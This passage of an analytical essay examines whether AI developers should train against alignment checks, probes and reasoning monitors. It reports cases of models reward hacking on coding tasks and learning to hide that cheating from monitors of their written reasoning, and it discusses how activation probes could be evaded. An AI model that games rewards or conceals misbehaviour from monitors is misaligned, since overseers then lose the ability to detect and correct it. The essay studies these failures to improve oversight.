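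MacDermott contrasts this with training on the check by adding a penalty for failing it. In the example, every bad model that fails is very close to a bad model that passes, so training would probably make that small change and leave the chance of a good model near 10%. MacDermott compares the two approaches to two ways of finding a French speaker to give a million pounds to. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French, but if a poster announces the phrase and the prize, people who speak no French will look up the translation.

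The example assumes that evading the check is easier than becoming good. The experiments with penalties and rewards showed that this is sometimes false. The calculation for selection also has a weakness, because it assumes the attempts are independent.

A commenter on MacDermott's post expects a developer's models to tend to be good or bad together. Alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. In an extreme version, a coin toss decides whether all of the developer's models are good or all are bad. If all are bad, the developer can keep retraining until one evades detection.

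| Attempts allowed | Chance that at least one model passes if all are bad | Chance that a model that passes is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 84% |
| 3 | 27% | 79% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |

With unlimited attempts the last figure falls to 50%, so the check adds nothing. With independent attempts it would be 90% in every row. The number of failures is therefore important evidence. In the coin-toss case, a model that passes on the first attempt has a 90% chance of being good. That chance is 50% if the model passes after one failure and only 10% if it passes after two. A developer who says the final model passed should also report how many failed before it.

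Developers of large models can rarely afford to discard a model and start again. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes. Fixing whatever the monitor flags and testing the same model again is cheaper.

Let r be the share of such repairs that make a bad model good, while the rest only make it pass. Go back to the case where half of the models are good, and suppose that the developer repairs every model that fails until it passes, and that repairs don't harm good models. Out of 1,000 models, 500 were good from the start, 50 bad ones passed at once and 450 bad ones went for repair. The share of good models at the end is

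0.5 + 0.45r

The result is 50% if no repair is genuine, the same as with no check, and 72.5% if half are. To match the 90% from discarding failures, eight out of nine repairs have to be genuine. So each decision to fix can do more damage than a decision to discard, even though fixing involves the fewest decisions.

Adding a second check helps if it makes different errors from the first. In MacDermott's example, with a second, independent check of the same quality, the chance that a passing model is good would rise from 50% to 90%, but only 9% of models would pass both checks. If half of the bad models that pass one check also pass the other, the chance rises only to 64%.

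MacDermott concedes that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than sampling ideas at random, and that they usually aim for the highest score, not just a pass. But MacDermott argues that the process still involves a lot of trial and error, and that overfitting to validation data is in practice a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to MacDermott's post, objects that ordinary training losses already contain many proxies for alignment. It favors training on some measures and keeping others in reserve, because what a developer leaves out of training affects both the ability to measure alignment and the cost of retraining. That seems right for a developer who can do only one or two full training runs.

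### When developers penalised written reasoning

The clearest evidence from large developers concerns the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of arguments on both sides, the OpenAI team trained a model on coding tasks against a monitor that read its reasoning for signs of reward hacking, and the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

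Google later did something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

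If hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. To someone tracking only the vocabulary, the model would have appeared to improve a lot while it was cheating more.

In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

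Some of this should also apply to activation monitoring, because a probe's score could accidentally influence the reward too. The coding models that found cheats their probe already missed were doing much the same thing as a model that stops mentioning its hacks.

It is harder for a model to remove signs of a behaviour from its activations than from its written reasoning. Reinforcement learning acts directly on written reasoning, which is part of the output, but not on the activations behind a fixed text. A model can also stop writing about a computation while still doing it internally, but it has to keep any computation that its behaviour depends on. If a developer has penalised a probe's score, another probe should therefore have a better chance of finding the behaviour than another reader of the same text would have if the developer had penalised written reasoning.

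Evasion is harder for people to notice in activations than in written reasoning. They can compare a model's reasoning with its answer and notice that it left something out, but they can't tell from a list of numbers that a probe's score has fallen for the wrong reason. Developers may also not know how well a model can hide. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet. A developer who relies on probes would need a similar test of how well a model can control its activations.

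### How developers use internal monitors

Written reasoning is becoming less informative for other reasons too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

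Developers have said much less about whether such monitors' scores affect training. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that he would be very surprised if developers used internals to train frontier models in the near future. His reason is that large developers have highly optimised training systems that would be painful to change.

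Reward models are a weaker precedent for training against probes than they seem. A commenter on the essay points out that a reward model with a linear last step is basically a probe on the final layer, so developers have in a sense trained against probes for years, and nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability. But a reward model normally computes its own activations from the text, so the model in training gains nothing by changing its activations. The reward model is therefore closer to a probe on a frozen copy than to a probe on the model being trained.

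Internal monitors can put pressure on a model through the weaker routes even if no score enters a reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release with its tool for translating activations into text, and again found signs of unspoken awareness of being evaluated. Lindsey's team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and trace its causes. If a developer responds to such a finding by adjusting training until the tool no longer shows it, the outcome depends on r, the share of repairs that are genuine. r should be higher if the developer finds and removes the cause than if they add examples until the signs disappear.

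Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* advocates using interpretability to guide training, but accepts that naive training through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe. It therefore proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a developer needs to test a model thoroughly only once before deployment and can use much more compute to do so. For testing, the essay favours methods such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

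The essay also says this plan is limited because the most successful interpretability tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information. One change in the representations could therefore defeat several of them. The essay says all the potential solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

### Whether to train on interpretability at all

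In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz nicknamed this kind of training the "most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique used to analyse that method. Developers use this analysis to learn that a model is misbehaving, and Mowshowitz expects training on it to destroy the information when they most need it. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the rule and a similar warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2022, that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

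A commenter on Nanda's essay adds that developers can check a model's behaviour against its written reasoning, and that reasoning against its internals, but have nothing to check the internals against. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, the model may only have disguised its internals.

Nanda replies that all training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants. He sees no fundamental reason to accept this for behaviour but forbid it for internals, because whether it is acceptable depends on facts that nobody has established. There are also many tools for monitoring internals, so if linear probes fail, non-linear probes or activation oracles may still work. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth also rejects the distinction between behaviour and internals. He thinks even training against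 detectors of bad outputs is a mistake, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

The evidence doesn't fully support Mowshowitz's rule of training only on outputs. Such training can still weaken a probe, as ordinary fine-tuning often did to Duan's probes. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, labels from a text classifier did more damage than labels from probes. But the rule is a sensible default for a developer who has no independent way to count the bad behaviour, because that developer couldn't tell whether training against a probe had reduced the behaviour or taught the model to evade the probe.

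Nanda's argument in favor is that internals may let developers specify things that outputs can't show, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be worth protecting as a test. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector and considers the uses of interpretability in Anthropic's published safety assessments experimental. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise predicts that detectors will help researchers study ways of removing misalignment, including training against the detectors, and that more robust detectors will be more useful for this.

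The best reply is the same commenter's prediction that large developers will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation. According to the commenter, Anthropic originally optimised against written reasoning, and OpenAI still does so indirectly through deliberative alignment, without having shown that this method avoids obfuscation. Nanda answers that showing obfuscation is the easy part, and that he would probably assign it to a junior researcher. His answer supports doing the research in public on small models, where a failure harms nobody, but it is less reassuring about a large developer that trains on a model's internals before testing for obfuscation.

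Byrnes accepts Mowshowitz's rule for today's language models, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect any problematic thought, which he considers unlikely. He defends a different design, modelled on the brain. People can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to activations inside a person's learned model of the world. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward responds to beliefs but directly changes only desires, so no gradient pushes the beliefs into a form that the reward system can't read.

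In a correction dated 13 February 2026, Byrnes conceded that if a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm occurs by chance, training could still reinforce it. Partly evasive plans could also earn some reward and gradually lead to such a plan.

The frozen copy in Goodfire's work on false claims has a similar structure and the same weakness. Without a frozen copy, Byrnes's design is hard to apply to language models, because they don't store beliefs and desires in separate places. A commenter suggests gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen weights, but notes that weights responsible only for desires may not exist.

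Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a less restrictive rule that lets developers train on some measures of alignment if they keep another out of training and don't train on anything remotely similar to it. It fits the experiments better than a ban because it permits methods that worked and requires the check that would reveal a failure.

It is hard to decide which monitors count as similar. A developer can measure beforehand how often two monitors miss the same examples, but must run the training to find out whether both get worse when a model trains against one of them. The obvious experiment is to train models against one monitor at a time and record how much worse each of the others becomes at detecting the bad behaviour that remains.

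A developer can also make a held-out monitor less reliable without training on it. Each time they discard or repair a model because of the monitor's score, the next model is a little more likely to be one the monitor misses. The coin-toss table shows how quickly this can matter. A developer who follows Kokotajlo's rule should therefore log every decision that depended on the held-out monitor, and keep at least one other monitor that nobody consults until the end.

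Training on a probe's score looks defensible if no gradient passes through the probe, the model can easily learn the honest behaviour, and the penalties for detected cheating and for departing from an honest reference model are strong enough. The developer also needs held-out measures that fail in different ways from the probe. No experiment has yet shown that these conditions are enough for a frontier model.

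### Predictions that could prove wrong

These predictions extend results from small models to deployed ones. The control in each comparison is a model trained the same way but without the monitor.

| How the monitor affected the model | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used the score from the current model's activations | new kinds of bad answer appear first, and scores on saved bad texts fall later | scores on saved bad texts fall well before any new kind of bad answer appears |
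| Reward used the score from a frozen copy | the monitor misses new bad answers, but scores on saved ones change no more than in the control | a clearly larger fall than in the control, across several seeds |
| Score labelled or filtered a fixed dataset | most of the remaining bad answers are of kinds that the monitor missed from the start | the original monitor catches the remaining bad answers as often as it caught those in the dataset |
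| Developer chose among about 20 models | scores on saved bad texts fall by at most about two standard deviations of the ordinary variation between models | a much larger fall, or one that grows with every generation of models |
| Developer repaired what the monitor flagged | alarms fall faster than an independent count of bad behaviour | both fall by the same proportion, repair after repair |

The prediction about frozen copies is the least certain, because training changes text and activations together and nobody has published a long run at large scale. The prediction about repairs assumes that developers treat symptoms more often than causes, so better tools for tracing causes could make it wrong.

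Harder tasks should make all of these problems worse, as they did in the coding runs, so monitors should lose less accuracy on tasks the model usually solves than on tasks it rarely solves. A large developer could refute this prediction by finding that its monitors lose just as much accuracy on the tasks the model usually solves.

As written reasoning reveals less, developers will probably base more decisions on activations, and some of those decisions will unintentionally affect training. By the end of 2028, at least one large developer will probably disclose that an activation monitor's output accidentally reached a model's training. Google has already disclosed a similar accident involving written reasoning. If no developer does so, they may have kept monitor output out of training, or they may not have checked whether it got in.
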